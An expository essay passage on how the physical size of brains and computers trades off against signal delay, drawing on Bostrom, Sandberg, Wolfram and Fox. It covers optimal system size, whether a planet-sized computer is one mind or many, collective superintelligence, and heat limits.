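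Combining what different copies have learned is harder than making the copies. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that regularly synchronise their databases, so that each has everything the others learned in the previous hour. He says this requires a standard format for memories. DiLoCo already combines what separate learners have learned, but in a more limited way, since they start from the same model and train for the same purpose.

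### Local work and rare messages

Doing most of the work locally helps brains as much as it helps computers. Sandberg argues that people can react quickly, even though the brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, because fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems intervene when necessary. He conjectures that a much larger mind could add more levels of this kind, with the top levels working very slowly and the levels below handling nearly all the detail.

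A simple calculation shows how much rare messages help. Suppose a job would take one unit a time W, and N units packed into a solid block share it equally. The units have to stop K times for a signal to cross the whole block. If a signal takes a time a to pass one unit, the total time is

time = W/N + K × a × N^(1/3).

More units shorten the work but lengthen the waits. The total is shortest when

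N = (3W / Ka)^(3/4).

Beyond this size, returns are negative because extra units slow the job down. But the best size depends on the task. If the units exchange messages a sixteenth as often, the best size is eight times as large, and if they never need to wait for each other, there is no best size. The same formula applies to neurons and chips, with different values of W and a.

It also assumes that the job stays the same as the system grows. A larger system often handles larger jobs, and if W grows in proportion to N while K stays the same, the time per job rises only because the block gets wider. Capacity can therefore rise even as the delay gets longer.

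But brains can't save wire by cutting too many of their long links. Fox describes a 2009 brain-scanning study by Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues, in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQ scores. In the same year, Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that people with more direct and faster communication between areas had better working memory. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that adding long links would improve performance, and Bullmore's group tested only 29 people. Still, they suggest that a brain's few long links are important.

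### One mind or many?

If distant parts of a system rarely communicate, it may be more natural to describe the system as a group of minds than as one mind. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 km wide, because light covers that distance in a tenth of a second. Zeus could respond to an outsider about as quickly as a person would, but one part of it would complete 60 billion steps before receiving a signal from the far side.

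In the blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg returned to planet-sized computers. A computer with a radius of 6,000 km can run at only about 25 cycles per second if all its parts must stay in step. The alternative is a hierarchy of smaller systems, each synchronised internally, that exchange messages on slower timescales. In a reply to a reader, he allows that such a computer could house a single giant intellect or a society of minds.

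In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram bases the distinction on how many streams of decisions a system produces. Brains take in signals from millions of sensors but reduce them to one sequence of actions, perhaps because an animal can move in only one direction at a time. He thinks this explains why people have a single thread of conscious experience. More neurons in the same architecture would still produce one thread. A mind with several threads that branch and merge would need a different architecture, which he calls "multiway."

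A planet-sized computer that produced one stream of decisions would be one mind by Wolfram's standard, however slowly its parts communicated, but many minds by a standard based on close communication. Wolfram's standard fits human experience better. Sandberg notes that the conscious mind experiences itself as unified despite its internal delays, and even when the corpus callosum is missing. So a sense of unity doesn't require fast links everywhere, but it doesn't show that one mind is present, since a mind could be wrong about itself.

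The performance of the whole doesn't depend on which label is right. Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current system across many general fields (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). The definition doesn't require the intellects to have a shared experience. Fox regards a honeybee colony as a collective smarter than the sum of its parts, and thinks people may extend their intelligence further through society and technology than through larger brains.

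Groups face a communication problem that a single brain avoids. Wolfram argues that one brain can't send its raw neural activity to another because each brain represents things differently. A thought has to be converted into words or another standard form, which loses some detail. Copies of one AI model share the same internal format, at least until further training makes them diverge, so they could in principle exchange more detailed information. A large digital system could then be more tightly integrated than a human organisation with the same communication delays.

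### Larger but slower

Whether a slower system can be more capable depends on how much of its work can run in parallel. If capability means total computation, a slower system clearly can be more capable. In the BT Laboratories measure, for instance, capacity grows as the two-thirds power of the number of synapses even though each response takes longer.

Slowing down can even make greater size possible, because a larger system has more trouble getting rid of heat. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a sphere of very efficient processors that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. At full speed, its radius could be at most 470 m. Slowing each processor to about 3% of full speed cuts its heat output a thousandfold and allows a radius of 470 km. The larger sphere has a billion times the volume and does about 30 million times as much computation per second.

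However, the larger sphere would be less unified. Because its steps take about 32 times as long, each synchronised part could be 32 times as wide, but the whole sphere would be 1,000 times as wide, so it would contain about 30,000 times as many separate parts. The extra computation would therefore be useful mainly for work those parts could do independently. The design is also far beyond current technology, and the calculation leaves out the space for wiring that dominates Zeus.

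Wolfram similarly suggests that larger brains could distinguish more concepts, hold more in working memory and reach higher levels of abstraction, but would probably take longer to decide because they would have more information to combine. His main evidence is that artificial neural networks have gained new abilities as they have grown, and that animals with smaller brains generally react faster. This evidence doesn't show how much a larger biological brain would gain, and he doesn't calculate a limit from wiring or delay.

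He does propose a limit that comes from the task. Some processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that in general the only way to find their outcome is to work through every step. Brains succeed by finding regularities that let them skip steps, and a larger brain could use more of them. Where there are no such regularities, extra neurons can't reduce the number of steps.

Bostrom's collective superintelligence has the same weakness, since it is strongest at tasks that many minds can work on in parallel. But *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on his book, also summarises his argument that different forms of superintelligence could eventually lead to one another. A large, slow collective might design a faster machine for the tasks it couldn't divide, so with enough time it could achieve more than its immediate abilities suggest.

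When the steps of a task must run in sequence, the speed of each step matters more than the size of the system. Bostrom estimates that any task a brain completes in less than a second can involve little more than 100 sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen. A 2 GHz processor runs 2 billion cycles per second. If every step depends on the result of the last, a small machine with short internal distances will finish before a large one built from the same parts.
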